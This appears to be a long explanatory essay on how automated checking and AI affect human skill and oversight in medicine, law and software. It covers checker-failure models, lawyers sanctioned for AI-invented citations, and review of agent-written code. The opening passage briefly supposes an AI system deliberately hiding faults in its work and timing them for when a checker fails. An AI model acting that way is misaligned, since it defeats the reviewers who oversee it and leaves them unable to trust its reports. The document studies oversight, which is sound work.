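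The best checker is still worth buying, because over a long period that includes failures, the organisation with it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest. But these averages assume that errors are equally common at all times. Gan and Gan note that an attacker would choose to act just after the checker failed, when the organisation with the best checker misses 78.5% of errors. This could matter for overseeing an AI system that might deliberately hide faults in its work.

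In the model, protecting against the worst case adds fairly little to total costs. Requiring reviewers to always be able to catch at least half of errors unaided adds nothing with the two weaker checkers and about 15% with the best. An organisation can also flag more work during a failure. Accepting a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5% raises detection at the start of the failure from 21.5% to 50.6% without any more skill, but reviewers must deal with four times as many false alarms.

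An organisation that does not pay for all the harm it causes will keep less skill. With the middle checker, an organisation that bears only 30% of the cost of missed errors catches 23% of them when the checker first fails, compared with 50% for one that bears the full cost. This is another reason, besides those Ide gave, for firms to train too little. Even a firm that keeps all its staff may let their skill decline if its customers bear most of the cost of mistakes.

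### How much skill to hold in reserve

An organisation might plan to retrain its reviewers once the checker fails, but they would have to keep working during the training. Gan and Gan calculate how much skill the organisation must have at the start to get through that time. Suppose it needs a skill level of 1, loses 10% of its skill each period without practice, and must wait four periods for new training to have any effect. The reviewers must then rely on their existing skill for the present period and the next three.

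If they start at exactly 1, their skill falls to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.729, so they fall short from the second period onwards. To still have 1 in the fourth period, they must start with 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.372. In general:

starting skill = required skill ÷ (share kept each period)^(lag − 1)

When the failure begins, the organisation therefore needs 37% more skill than the minimum. It needs less if the checker is repaired sooner, if reviewers regain skill by doing the work by hand, or if trainees who started earlier are about to qualify.

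Because of that last exception, the surplus of seniors a field needs depends on how many juniors it has in training. In the worked example, a field loses 5% of its seniors a year and needs eight years to train new ones. If nobody were in training when the field suddenly needed its full checking ability, it would have to start with about 1.43 times the seniors it required (1 ÷ 0.95⁷). With its usual 50 trainees qualifying every year, it would need no surplus. A field that stops training juniors therefore loses part of its reserve immediately, years before the number of seniors begins to fall.

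### When the result does not hold

Gan and Gan's main result, that a better checker leads an organisation to keep less human skill, depends on the checker making that skill less valuable. Some tools instead increase its value. A system that produces detailed but ambiguous evidence may be useful only to an expert, so a hospital that bought it would have a reason to train more experts.

In the model, a better checker always makes skill less valuable if the permitted false-alarm rate is above about 2.3%. With a stricter limit, this may not hold for a weak checker, but it still holds if the checker can catch at least half of errors without trained staff. Today's best checkers may well do that on many tasks. The result also requires people to contribute while the checker is working. If they matter only when it fails, a better checker does not by itself make their skill less valuable.

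Other assumptions affect how serious the loss would be. In the simulation, skill declines by 15% per period. If skill instead lasts for years without practice, a long spell of automation does little harm. The loss also matters less if the organisation has a second checker or can wait. A hospital whose AI breaks down can postpone a routine colonoscopy, but not one for a bleeding patient. The simulation also assumes that people know when the checker has failed. If the checker starts missing a new type of error, people may not notice and may go on trusting it.

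The Polish study only partly supports the model. Gan and Gan cite it as the closest evidence for their concern, but accept that it cannot separate lost skill from less effort or a different mix of patients. In the model, skill declines because people practise less, but the Polish doctors still did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI, and the number they did without it was not much lower than before.

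### Can planned practice replace routine work?

If AI takes over routine work, hospitals could try to preserve skill with simulators, regular sessions without AI, or tests with known errors. Some regulators already require recent practice from workers such as airline pilots and nuclear reactor operators.

Simulators have the best evidence behind them. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 analysis of earlier studies by McGaghie and colleagues, which found that simulation combined with deliberate practice (repeating a particular task with feedback on each attempt) taught specific medical skills better than traditional clinical training. In colonoscopy, research summarised by Orzeszko and colleagues found that early, intensive simulator training improved trainees' later work on patients, and that skills learned on virtual-reality simulators lasted several months. Altal and colleagues describe a review that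 found similar benefits but concluded that simulators work best as a supplement to bedside teaching.

These results are encouraging for teaching someone to handle the instrument, but they are weaker evidence that a simulator can teach a doctor to recognise the full variety of growths found in thousands of patients. Several months is also short compared with a career, so doctors would probably need to return to the simulator regularly.

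Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend periodic sessions without AI for trainees, and van de Sande and colleagues recommend them for practising doctors. But the Polish clinics were already switching the AI off for nearly half of their colonoscopies. If their doctors did lose skill, switching it off was not enough to prevent that. This may be because a doctor who misses an adenoma in a session without AI usually never finds out. A hospital could run the AI on the recording afterwards and show the doctor what it found. This feedback would make the session closer to deliberate practice.

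If AI raises the detection rate by eight points, as the trials suggest, doctors in AI-off sessions would miss adenomas in about eight more patients out of every 100, though mostly small ones. If studies of everyday practice are right that AI often makes little difference, patients would lose little from these sessions, but hospitals would also have less reason to buy the AI.

Planted errors could provide feedback without putting anyone at risk. Gan and Gan propose adding known errors to work that experts have already verified, then testing reviewers with and without the automated checker. Adenomas can't be planted in patients, but a hospital could test doctors on recorded colonoscopies that experts had examined closely. This would measure how well doctors recognise growths, but not how well they steer the camera.

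Comparing the scores can also reveal automation bias. If the reviewers' d′² with the checker is lower than their own d′² plus the checker's, they may be deferring to it when they should not, although they and the checker may also be noticing the same things. The tests have to be large, because one with 100 faulty and 100 sound items can tell a reviewer who catches half of errors from one who catches 90%, but is too small to detect the skill loss simulated for one period. The tests also measure only how well reviewers catch the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant.

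Gan and Gan suggest finding out whether AI causes deskilling by giving teams a checking tool at different times, in random order, and regularly testing all of them without it. Teams still waiting for the tool would serve as the comparison group that the Polish study lacked, so a change such as the suspension of screening would affect both groups. If some teams also randomly received extra training, the same study could show whether planned practice prevents the decline.

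## Law: lawyers who sign AI-drafted work and the juniors who used to draft it

Gan and Gan suggested planting errors in finished work to test how well people check it. Since 2023, language models' mistakes have accidentally given lawyers a crude version of this test. When asked for legal authorities, a model sometimes invents a court decision with a plausible name and reference, or attributes a false quotation to a real decision. A lawyer can find the error in a few minutes by looking up the decision, so when a court filing cites an invented case, usually nobody has checked the citation.

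Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about such errors. It listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them American, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a software vendor. *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype* (Mukunda, 2026) put the total at 1,333 in late April, up from about 90 a year earlier. The database therefore grew by about 3.4 cases a day in the year to April and about five a day from then to October.

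The total is a poor measure of how careful lawyers are. Charlotin counts only cases in which a court dealt with the invented material, so the total leaves out fakes that nobody noticed. Other people send in examples, so publicity can raise the count. Mukunda notes that many of the filings came from small firms or people without a lawyer. The count can also rise even as the tools improve, because more people use them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues in which specialist legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, but those figures are for an older generation of tools.

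### From draft to signature

The best-known early case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. In early 2023 the lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a brief, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it without reading the cases it cited, six of which did not exist. The lawyers stood by the brief after the other side questioned it, and in June the judge ordered them and their firm to pay $5,000, as the ABA Journal reported. They also had to write to each judge they had falsely named as the author of an opinion. Schwartz said he had not known ChatGPT could make cases up.

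Richard Rollo, who filed a brief with similar errors in Delaware in January 2026, chaired the AI subcommittee at his firm, Richards, Layton & Finger. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the firm had a written policy requiring an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and that more than 200 employees had completed its training on the ethics of AI.

The case, *Leiske v. Kidd*, concerned the payment of legal fees. Rollo was leading a test of an AI search tool that the firm had not approved for general use, and he used it to draft and shorten arguments. He gave the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal to check, then filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself or rechecking the citations after the two had finished. Five days later, the opposing lawyers told the court that the brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and false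 statements of law.

The junior lawyer and the paralegal had left errors in the brief, and the partner who signed it had relied on them instead of checking it himself. The corrected brief he filed the next day is harder to excuse, because by then he knew that something was wrong. It removed the quotation marks from false statements but kept the statements. In one example from Lori Will's order in *Leiske v. Kidd* (2026), the brief cited a 2002 decision, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*, for the principle that people entrusted with running a company almost always have a financial stake aligned with it. The decision is real, but it concerns the use of company money for personal benefit and does not contain that principle.

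Sullivan & Cromwell, one of America's leading law firms, made a similar mistake in a New York bankruptcy case in April 2026. Its lawyers must complete two training modules before they can use AI tools. In its apology to the court (2026), the firm admitted that the people preparing the motion had not followed its AI policy, and that its separate review of citations had missed the AI's errors. The review also missed mistakes that people had apparently made by hand, so the AI's errors probably did not need to be unusually well disguised to get through.

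Above the Law (2026) describes a thorough manual review, in which a junior prints out the cited cases and compares each with the brief, and a mid-level lawyer then repeats the comparison. This takes patience and time but little expertise. These two failures are therefore better evidence that lawyers skip checks than that the profession has too few people able to do them.

### What a signature certifies

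Under Rule 11 of the Delaware court, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that existing law supports its legal arguments, to the best of the lawyer's knowledge after a reasonable inquiry. US federal courts have a similar rule. The judge in *Leiske v. Kidd* wrote that a lawyer cannot meet this duty by relying on a paralegal, let alone an AI program. A firm shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional. UNC Law Library also mentions a change to one state's court rules that requires lawyers to verify in their filings that the authorities exist and are cited accurately.

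In November, Will ordered Rollo to personally pay $2,500. She spared his firm because she considered its policy and training exceptional circumstances. She also did not require him to take an AI ethics course, since he had already taken several and led the firm's own training.

Other courts have gone further. A federal judge barred a California lawyer from an insurance case in Massachusetts and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge imposed sanctions that ended a case, and later ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to those who had exposed him.

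### The moral crumple zone

Courts punish the person who signed, which is fair only if that person could have prevented the error. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) described how a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

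One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank. The operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, so they concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error and gave less attention to the designers of the control room and to the managers who had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

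Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly the plane themselves. One of them pulled the nose up when he needed to push it down. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring highly automated aircraft. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but this plane still had the old ones. American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

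Elish argues only that the operators and pilots took more of the blame than their share of control justified, not that they made no mistakes. She also describes an automated system whose operators escaped blame. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, gave patients massive overdoses because of a software fault, while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. The technicians could learn of the overdoses only from patients' reports of pain. By the time the accidents became public, investigators had already spent months on them and found the manufacturer at fault.

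Her paper is about public perceptions of blame in accidents, not legal liability. Anyone applying it to lawyers' signatures would need to ask whether each signer had the skill to recognise an error, the time to find it and the authority to hold back the document.

### Three people who might sign

A lawyer who never opened the cited cases had all three. LoDuca could have looked up the six cases in *Mata*, and nobody forced Rollo to use an unapproved tool or to file without reading the authorities. Neither was in a moral crumple zone. Their signatures were nominal because they chose not to check the cases, and the courts were right to blame them.

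A partner who has an hour to approve 500 pages of AI-drafted contracts has the skill to check them but not the time. She has about seven seconds a page. If she reads 30 pages properly, at two minutes each, and ten pages contain a serious error, she has roughly a 46% chance of seeing at least one of them. If only one page is wrong, her chance is 6%. Her control therefore depends on whether she can refuse to sign. She is responsible for the result if she set the deadline or could move it. But if her firm would replace her with someone more compliant, much of the responsibility belongs to whoever set the deadline.

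Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that three lawyers broke conduct rules over a brief with invented authorities. In 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware fined two of them $3,000 but not the third, a local lawyer who said he had received the filing at the last minute and who took responsibility anyway. He had still broken the rules by signing it, although receiving it late may have spared him a fine.

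The third signer is a junior whose supervisor tells her to approve AI output on, say, pensions law, which she has never studied. Even with all week to check it, she cannot recognise a clause that pensions lawyers would know is dangerous. She could refuse, at some risk to her career, or ask for help if the firm still employs a pensions specialist. She has the least control of the three, and if the firm blames her for a bad clause, she is in a moral crumple zone. Conduct rules protect her only partly. The American Bar Association's model rules excuse a junior who follows a supervisor's reasonable answer to an arguable question, but not a junior who simply does as she is told.

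A shortage of experts would lead to more lawyers signing AI drafts they aren't competent to check. A firm with three pensions lawyers can have one of them check AI drafts, but if all three retire without being replaced, it must send the work elsewhere or find someone else to sign it. European law already tries to exclude signers who lack the competence, training or authority to oversee certain AI systems.

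### Does personal liability make people check?

Fear of blame gets lawyers to check carefully, at least after errors come to light. Sullivan & Cromwell learned of its errors on a Thursday evening. By Saturday it had reviewed every filing in the case and sent the court corrections to about 40 paragraphs, some for errors as minor as a wrong paragraph number. The firm clearly had people who could find the mistakes, and it assigned them to do so once its reputation was at stake. The policies and training at both firms are also partly a response to the risk of punishment.

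Punishing a few lawyers has not stopped others from filing false citations. The programmer Simon Willison had expected the publicity around *Mata* to deter other professionals from making the same mistake, but in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) he called that assumption naive. The National Law Review describes a lawyer who filed more false citations in a case where he had already been in trouble for them. The judge, Katherine Polk Failla, concluded that neither court orders nor the threat of sanctions had dissuaded him.

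But these cases are all failures, and nobody records how many lawyers looked up every case they cited because they feared being listed in Charlotin's database. The count could rise even if liability deters some lawyers. If ten times as many lawyers used AI as in 2023 and the number of bad filings rose fivefold, each user would be half as likely to file one. To measure the effect of liability, researchers would need to know how many filings AI helped to write, which courts do not generally record.

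The fines are small for a well-paid lawyer. A $2,500 fine equals two and a half hours of billing at $1,000 an hour, so embarrassment and the loss of clients probably deter more than the money. Fines also work only on people who could have done better. A fine may persuade a lawyer like Rollo to read the cases next time, but the junior would still not know pensions law and the partner would still need another 15 hours.

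Will's decision to spare the firm is useful because it gives other firms a reason to write policies and run courses. But it gives them less reason to pay for hours of checking, which cost far more than a course. Cline (2026), in *Who learns to think like a lawyer*, argues that rules of professional responsibility cannot make up for the practice lawyers lose when AI does their junior work. The rules can identify who must answer for a document, but that person still needs a way to learn the law.

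### Checking a citation and judging an argument

Software can prevent much of the embarrassment by checking that every case cited in a brief exists and comparing each quotation with the original. These checks would have caught the six invented cases in *Mata* and the fabricated quotations in Rollo's first brief.

It would not have caught everything in his second. *Perconti* is a real case, and once the quotation marks were gone there was no quotation to compare. A person or system had to read the decision and notice that it did not support the claim. A good language model can often do this too, by comparing a sentence in the brief with the text of the case. Checking the accuracy of citations may therefore soon need few people, and a profession would not need to train thousands of juniors just to do it.

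Judging whether an argument is sound is a larger task. A brief may describe every case correctly and still rely on one that later courts have quietly stopped following, or make a point that wins this motion but contradicts what the client must say at trial. With a contract, there may be no authority to look up. Suppose an AI system drafts a standard clause limiting a supplier's liability to the fees it has received. The wording is perfect, but the client is a hospital handing over patient records, and a data breach could cost it 50 times the fees. An AI system given these facts might raise the problem, but somebody still has to supply them and decide what risk the hospital should accept.

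Mistakes in contracts can also stay hidden longer. In *Leiske v. Kidd* and the Sullivan & Cromwell case, opposing lawyers found the errors because they stood to gain by exposing them. The other party to a contract may gain by keeping quiet about a mistake in its favour, which the client may discover only in a dispute years later. Charlotin's database therefore covers the part of legal work with unusually strong outside checks.

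In *The training crisis*, an essay for Harvard Law School's Center on the Legal Profession, Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins (2026) consider an invented citation easy to catch and a plausible but subtly wrong contract clause hard to catch. As AI improves, they argue, its remaining errors become subtler, so finding them takes more judgement just as lawyers get less of the training that builds it.

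### What junior work taught

Roberts and Wilkins write that junior lawyers acquire that judgement by drafting hundreds of clauses, sitting in on dozens of negotiations and having a senior partner tear their work apart and explain why.

In document review, juniors read thousands of emails and files to find the few that matter to a lawsuit. They learn to recognise damaging evidence in ordinary office prose, and to spot privileged material, such as confidential advice from a lawyer, that the other side is not entitled to see. Legal research teaches them which decisions judges still take seriously, often through leads that come to nothing. Writing a first draft exposes gaps in their understanding, because a junior who cannot get from one paragraph to the next has usually found a missing step in the argument. The partner's corrections then show her what she did not know to look for. Cline argues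 that the profession produces expertise through these errors and corrections, and that firms would be wrong to treat them as waste.

AI now does all three kinds of work. Roberts and Wilkins find the same gap between private and public benefit that Ide modelled. Firms would happily hire lawyers trained elsewhere, as in-house legal departments have done for years.

The old system may not have been a good one, though. Roberts and Wilkins say nobody has shown that exhausted juniors learn efficiently from reading documents at 3 a.m., let alone that they need to do it for years. Bloomberg Government's *Legal Mentorship Was Already Broken. AI Just Made It Obvious* argues that juniors competed for a busy partner's attention, feedback depended on who had time, and a steady supply of drafting let firms assume that training was taking place. If most of the learning came from a small share of the hours,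 a firm that knew which hours those were could automate the rest and lose little training.

Roberts and Wilkins also take seriously other ways of building expertise, such as simulated negotiations, or mentors whom firms assign instead of leaving juniors to manage alone. Their main doubt is whether people learn as well when nothing is at stake. A junior may read a contract more closely when a client could lose money over it. They point out that airlines have used simulators for years but still make pilots serve as co-pilots before taking command.

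The comparison supports a mixture of simulation and supervised practice more than the old apprenticeship. A law firm could train juniors on simulated contracts for some months and then give them small real ones, with a senior lawyer reading every draft. The amount of real work they would need is unknown and probably differs between tax lawyers and trial lawyers.

### Are law firms taking on fewer beginners?

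The National Association for Law Placement reported that 93.4% of 2024 American law graduates whose employment status was known had a job about ten months after graduating, the highest rate it had recorded. By contrast, young people's employment has fallen across AI-exposed American jobs as a whole. On this evidence, law does not fit the argument's first premise, that employers are training fewer juniors.

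Large American firms usually recruit students well before they graduate, so many of the job offers behind this figure date from 2023, when AI could do much less of a junior's work. For the same reason, a firm that decided in 2026 to halve its intake would hardly affect such statistics until 2028 or later. The figure also covers jobs of every kind, including some outside the law.

Even if firms keep hiring juniors, a junior can have a job and learn little from it. In Canadian Lawyer's *AI risks hollowing out the law firm apprenticeship model*, a student graduating in 2026 writes that students are less concerned that AI will take their jobs than that the apprenticeship will not make them competent enough to keep them. In a LexisNexis survey of 873 British lawyers, 72% feared that juniors using AI would struggle to develop legal reasoning, and 69% worried about new lawyers' verification skills,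 according to Legal Futures' *Lawyers worried about impact of AI on training next generation*. These are opinions about other people's learning, and experienced professionals have often thought that beginners were getting worse.

In England and Wales, aspiring solicitors must complete two years of qualifying work experience, so the profession cannot replace its members unless someone takes on beginners. In most American states, a graduate who passes the bar exam can practise without having done any supervised work. The English rule guarantees time in a legal workplace, but a trainee could spend much of it approving AI drafts.

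### New ways to train juniors

Some people in the profession think approving AI drafts could be good training. Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to lawyers, argues that juniors will learn by building and supervising the systems that write first drafts. It says they will do less busywork and be trained more deliberately in verification and judgement. A junior who reviews 20 drafts a week sees more variety than one who writes two.

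A junior lawyer given an AI draft starts from a fluent answer, so the remedy Wu proposed for trainee radiologists would suit her too. She could write her own clause before seeing the AI's. The firm would have to pay for her draft as well as the AI's, and few clients would agree to cover the cost.

AI might free enough time for senior lawyers to train juniors. *How AI is hollowing out the legal profession's judgment pipeline* (Runyon, 2026) cites a Thomson Reuters forecast that AI will save lawyers five hours a week. In a firm of 100 lawyers, that would be 500 hours a week, and a tenth of that time would give each of 25 juniors two hours a week with a senior lawyer. But a firm that bills by the hour is strongly tempted to bill clients for the time instead.

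A more ambitious proposal would take that decision away from individual firms. Thomson Reuters' *Honing legal judgment* describes a legal education fund, paid for by a small percentage of the revenue from legal services. Firms that poach trained lawyers would share the cost with firms that train them, somewhat as public money supports American hospitals that train radiologists. Law schools, employers and state regulators would have to cooperate and agree on what the fund was paying for, since the profession has no accepted definition of legal judgement. The fund could easily count juniors' hours with a mentor, but it would need something like Gan and Gan's planted errors to find out whether the juniors had become better at spotting a bad clause.

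## Software: reviewing code that no person wrote

Many software teams correct junior work through code review. A developer submits a proposed change, often called a pull request. A colleague sees which lines of code it would add or remove, asks questions, requests corrections and then approves or rejects it.

Suppose a junior developer at an online shop writes a page that shows customers their past orders. The page finds an order by its number and seems to work. A senior colleague notices that the code never checks who is asking, so anyone who changes the number in the URL can read a stranger's order. The team fixes the flaw before it exposes anyone's address, and the junior learns to think about permission when she writes code that fetches private data. The senior also learns what the junior doesn't yet know and can review her next change with that in mind.

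Employers got much of this training as a side effect, because they needed the junior's code anyway. An AI agent, a system that plans and carries out tasks by itself, can now write the order page in minutes. The senior can still spot the missing check and have the agent add it, but no junior learns from the correction.

### How much code AI writes

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). Engineers still had to approve it. A 2026 survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, put the AI-generated share at 47% and found that 90% of developers used coding agents every week (Cross, *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code*, 2026). In a survey by Sonar, a software company, 1,149 professionals estimated that AI had generated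 or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. These figures measure different things, and EconoTimes notes that nobody has measured the share for the whole industry.

The percentages also don't show how much more code there is to review. If people write as much as before and AI now produces 75% of the total, the total has quadrupled. If AI's share is 47%, the total has nearly doubled. But if AI only writes code that people would otherwise have written, reviewers have no more to read than before.

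Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, found that AI had automated some parts of AI research but had not significantly accelerated the whole process. About 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, still needed a person to steer the AI or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). This shows that a company with some of the best tools available still needed people who understood its software. The figure doesn't measure how much code people reviewed, because someone can steer an agent without reading its code closely.

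### Mentors with too much to read

Code review can suffer long before senior developers become scarce. In *Mentorship, Interrupted*, Xing, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied Google Summer of Code, a programme that pays newcomers a stipend to work on open-source projects with mentors. Some later return as mentors, so the programme is a small source of future experts. The researchers analysed the mentors' mailing-list discussions about AI, then interviewed 15 mentors and administrators in June and July 2026.

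One mentor described contributors who submitted 5,000 lines of code and expected a review within two days. At 400 lines an hour, reviewing that much code would take more than 12 hours. Another mentor no longer trusted that any human had checked the code before submitting it. A third ran extra tests when contributors disclosed using AI, which added an estimated 20% to 30% to the review time. One organisation left the programme because the work exceeded its capacity.

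The mentors also found it harder to tell what newcomers understood. One chose an applicant with a convincing proposal who turned out not to know how to use Git, the standard tool for recording changes to code. When another asked contributors why they had made a change, they replied with AI-written answers.

Some organisations ban AI for certain work, but mentors said it was almost impossible to prove that AI had written something. Xing and colleagues prefer rules that require contributors to understand what they submit. A mentor can enforce such a rule by asking why a contributor chose an approach and how they tested it, which also teaches the contributor something. But these conversations take time, and the mentors are already short of it. The researchers did not interview any newcomers, so the study reports only what mentors think newcomers are learning.

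### An experiment on learning with AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Anthropic researchers Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested the effect on learning directly, in a randomised trial with 52 mostly junior software engineers. All had used the Python programming language at least weekly for more than a year, but none knew Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that helps a program do several things at once, such as downloading a file while still responding to the user.

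According to Anthropic's own account of the trial, participants had a ten-minute warm-up and then 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity* describes the first feature as a timer that printed each passing second while other parts of the program ran. One group could use an AI assistant that saw their code and could write the correct answer if asked, while the other worked without AI. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI, mainly on debugging (finding and explaining faults), reading code and understanding concepts.

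The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group without AI. A gap that large would be unlikely if AI made no difference (p = 0.01), and it was widest on the debugging questions. The AI group finished in about 23 minutes and the other group in about 25, a difference that could easily be chance. Several participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The group without AI made more errors along the way, and Shen and Tamkin suspect that fixing those errors taught them to debug.

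The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used the assistant.

| How participants used AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Relied on AI to find and fix faults | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
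| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

People who used the assistant to understand the code learned about as much as those without it, or more. But participants chose their own approach, and people who ask for explanations may already be better learners. The top score comes from a group of only two people. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, warns that such small groups provide only weak evidence.

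The argument's third premise is that checking needs skill gained by doing the work. The trial is more direct evidence for this than the office study by Emanuel and colleagues, because its quiz mostly tested the reading and debugging that reviewers do.

But the trial lasted about 75 minutes, while becoming a senior developer takes years. The quiz came straight after the coding, so it did not measure what either group remembered a month later. An AI user who needed Trio again might have caught up, or might have delegated again and fallen further behind. At work, a junior also gets reviewers' comments and has to deal with the consequences of failures in her code. AI might even help her learn more over a year by letting her finish more projects.

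Anthropic says it is also unknown whether the effect fades as engineers gain experience, and whether help from AI differs from help from a person. A beginner whose colleague dictated the answers might have done just as badly on the quiz. But the assistant in the trial acted only when asked, and an agent that writes and tests a whole feature probably gives a junior engineer fewer chances to learn.

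### How experienced developers check agents

Experienced developers don't always read the code they approve. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and 13 had programmed for at least seven years.

The developers controlled agents in several ways. Before starting, some set limits, such as a list of things the agent must never delete. They planned the work with the agent and divided it into small tasks. They could watch the agent work, but rarely did. They did most of their checking afterwards, when they reviewed the result.

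They found this review difficult because they had not written the code and understood it only superficially. One spent a long time working out how to change a font size. When an agent fixed one fault, they felt they had to reread everything in case the fix had changed something else.

To save time, many approved the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it, or skimmed the code for anything odd. Some treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One asked two agents the same question and felt safer when they agreed, although both could have made the same mistake.

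Developers also tended to trust agents on subjects they did not know. One developer, who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier, read every line of a feature written in it, thought the code looked fine, and released it. This developer had the time and authority to check the code but perhaps not the skill to recognise a fault, much like the junior lawyer who has to approve a pensions clause.

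Others were stricter where mistakes would have serious consequences. One read and approved every line of code that other systems depended on, because colleagues would ask exactly how it worked. Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes meant only for demonstrations. Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to fast, complex systems rather than laziness.

The interviews record what developers said they did but don't measure how many faults they missed. Agents have also improved since 2025 and now take on larger tasks, so each review may cover far more code with fewer mistakes in it. In a survey of 21 mostly veteran users of coding agents, 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review and 12 about losing their own understanding of the code (*Hedwig*, 2026).

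### What tests catch without an expert

A software company can catch many errors without an expert. An automated test runs a piece of code and compares the result with the correct one, such as $30 for three books that cost $10 each. A type checker rejects some invalid operations before the program runs, such as adding a date to a price. In a trial release, the company gives a new version to perhaps 1% of users first and withdraws it if errors increase. Once somebody has set up these checks, a team can repeat them for every change with little effort.

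One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed went further, suggesting that if the tests captured everything the designer wanted, nobody would need to read the code, and AI could rewrite it whenever the requirements changed. But the developer thought people should take full responsibility for the tests. Somebody would still need to know what the program should do, even if they never read the code.

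Tests do not help when the people or agents writing them have misunderstood the requirements. Suppose an online shop promises refunds within 30 days of delivery. An agent counts the 30 days from the order date and writes tests that do the same, so they all pass. If delivery takes five days, customers have only 25 days after delivery to claim. A trial release may show nothing unusual, because the program runs smoothly while rejecting valid claims. A customer-service manager who had never written code might notice the mistake at once.

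Security flaws can also survive because checks may cover only normal use. The tests for the order page may confirm that customers can see their own orders without checking whether they can open someone else's, and ordinary users in a trial release are unlikely to try. An experienced reviewer thinks about how an attacker would use the page.

How often AI-written code is insecure depends on the model and the task. *AI Coding Writes 75% of Google Code but Fails Security* (Blake, 2026) reports that in 2025 the security company Veracode found that AI-generated code passed its security checks only 55% of the time. That figure does not describe Google's code, and models have improved since. It is also weak evidence for training more human reviewers, because automated checks can find many such flaws. They are less likely to catch the missing permission on the order page, because a scanner cannot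 tell from the code alone who should be allowed to see an order.

Code can also work correctly but be hard to maintain. In November 2026, the software company DesignVerse reported that unmanaged agents working on older systems used a firm's existing code less than 60% of the time (Constantin, 2026, *‘Serious questions’ on AI coding drift as agents miss firms’ own code*). If an agent writes its own tax calculation instead of using the firm's, both must be updated when the tax rate changes, and if somebody updates only one, the other will give wrong results. Rohde adds that a change can pass its own tests yet make the whole system too slow or fail to leave the records that auditors need.

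The third premise is therefore only partly true of software. Many errors can be found without an expert, and some require a person who knows the business better than the code. An experienced developer matters most for security, the program's overall structure and faults that nobody thought to test for.

Good tests can also make human review harder to do well. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 changes are faulty and tests catch 90 of them. A person who reviews the remaining 910 will find a fault in about one in 91, instead of one in ten, and the faults left will tend to be subtle. It is difficult to stay alert when almost everything is fine. A team could instead have seniors read only the changes that affect payments, permissions or personal data and rely on tests for the rest. It would need fewer reviewers, but juniors would lose the simple reviews they could have practised on.

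### New jobs for junior developers

Some companies are trying to keep junior jobs by changing what people do in them. In February 2026, IBM said it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States that year, including for software developers. It had rewritten the jobs so that junior developers would spend less time on routine coding and more with customers. Working with customers could teach them what the software is supposed to do, which would help them notice a mistake like the refund rule. But IBM did not say how many people it would hire, and a hiring plan cannot show whether the recruits will become good reviewers.

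Mark Russinovich and Scott Hanselman of Microsoft have proposed pairing juniors with senior engineers while both direct AI agents. With the order page, for example, the senior could ask the junior to list what might go wrong before the agent starts. They could then read the agent's code together, and the senior could wait for the junior to find the missing permission check. The junior would get the kind of practice that review used to provide, but a senior who spent five hours a week with each of two juniors would give up a quarter of a 40-hour week.

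Rivals can hire away the people a company trains, which is the central problem in Ide's model. Suppose training a junior for two years costs an employer $100,000 more than her work is worth. A rival that trained nobody could pay her an extra $20,000 a year for five years before it had spent as much.

Poaching is a weaker objection to training when the knowledge gained is useful mainly to one employer. A developer who knows why an old payment system treats one bank differently is worth more to the company that owns the system than to its competitors. General skills, such as finding security flaws, are easier to take elsewhere.

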